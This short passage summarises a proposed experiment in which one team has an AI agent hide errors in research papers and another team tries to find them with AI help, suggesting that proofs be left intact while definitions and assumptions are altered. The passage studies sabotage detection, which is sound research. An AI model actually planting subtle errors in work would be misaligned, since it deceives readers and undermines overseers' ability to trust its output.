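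Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment to measure how well people can detect errors in research. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. For theorems, the first team could leave every proof intact and tamper only with the definitions and assumptions.
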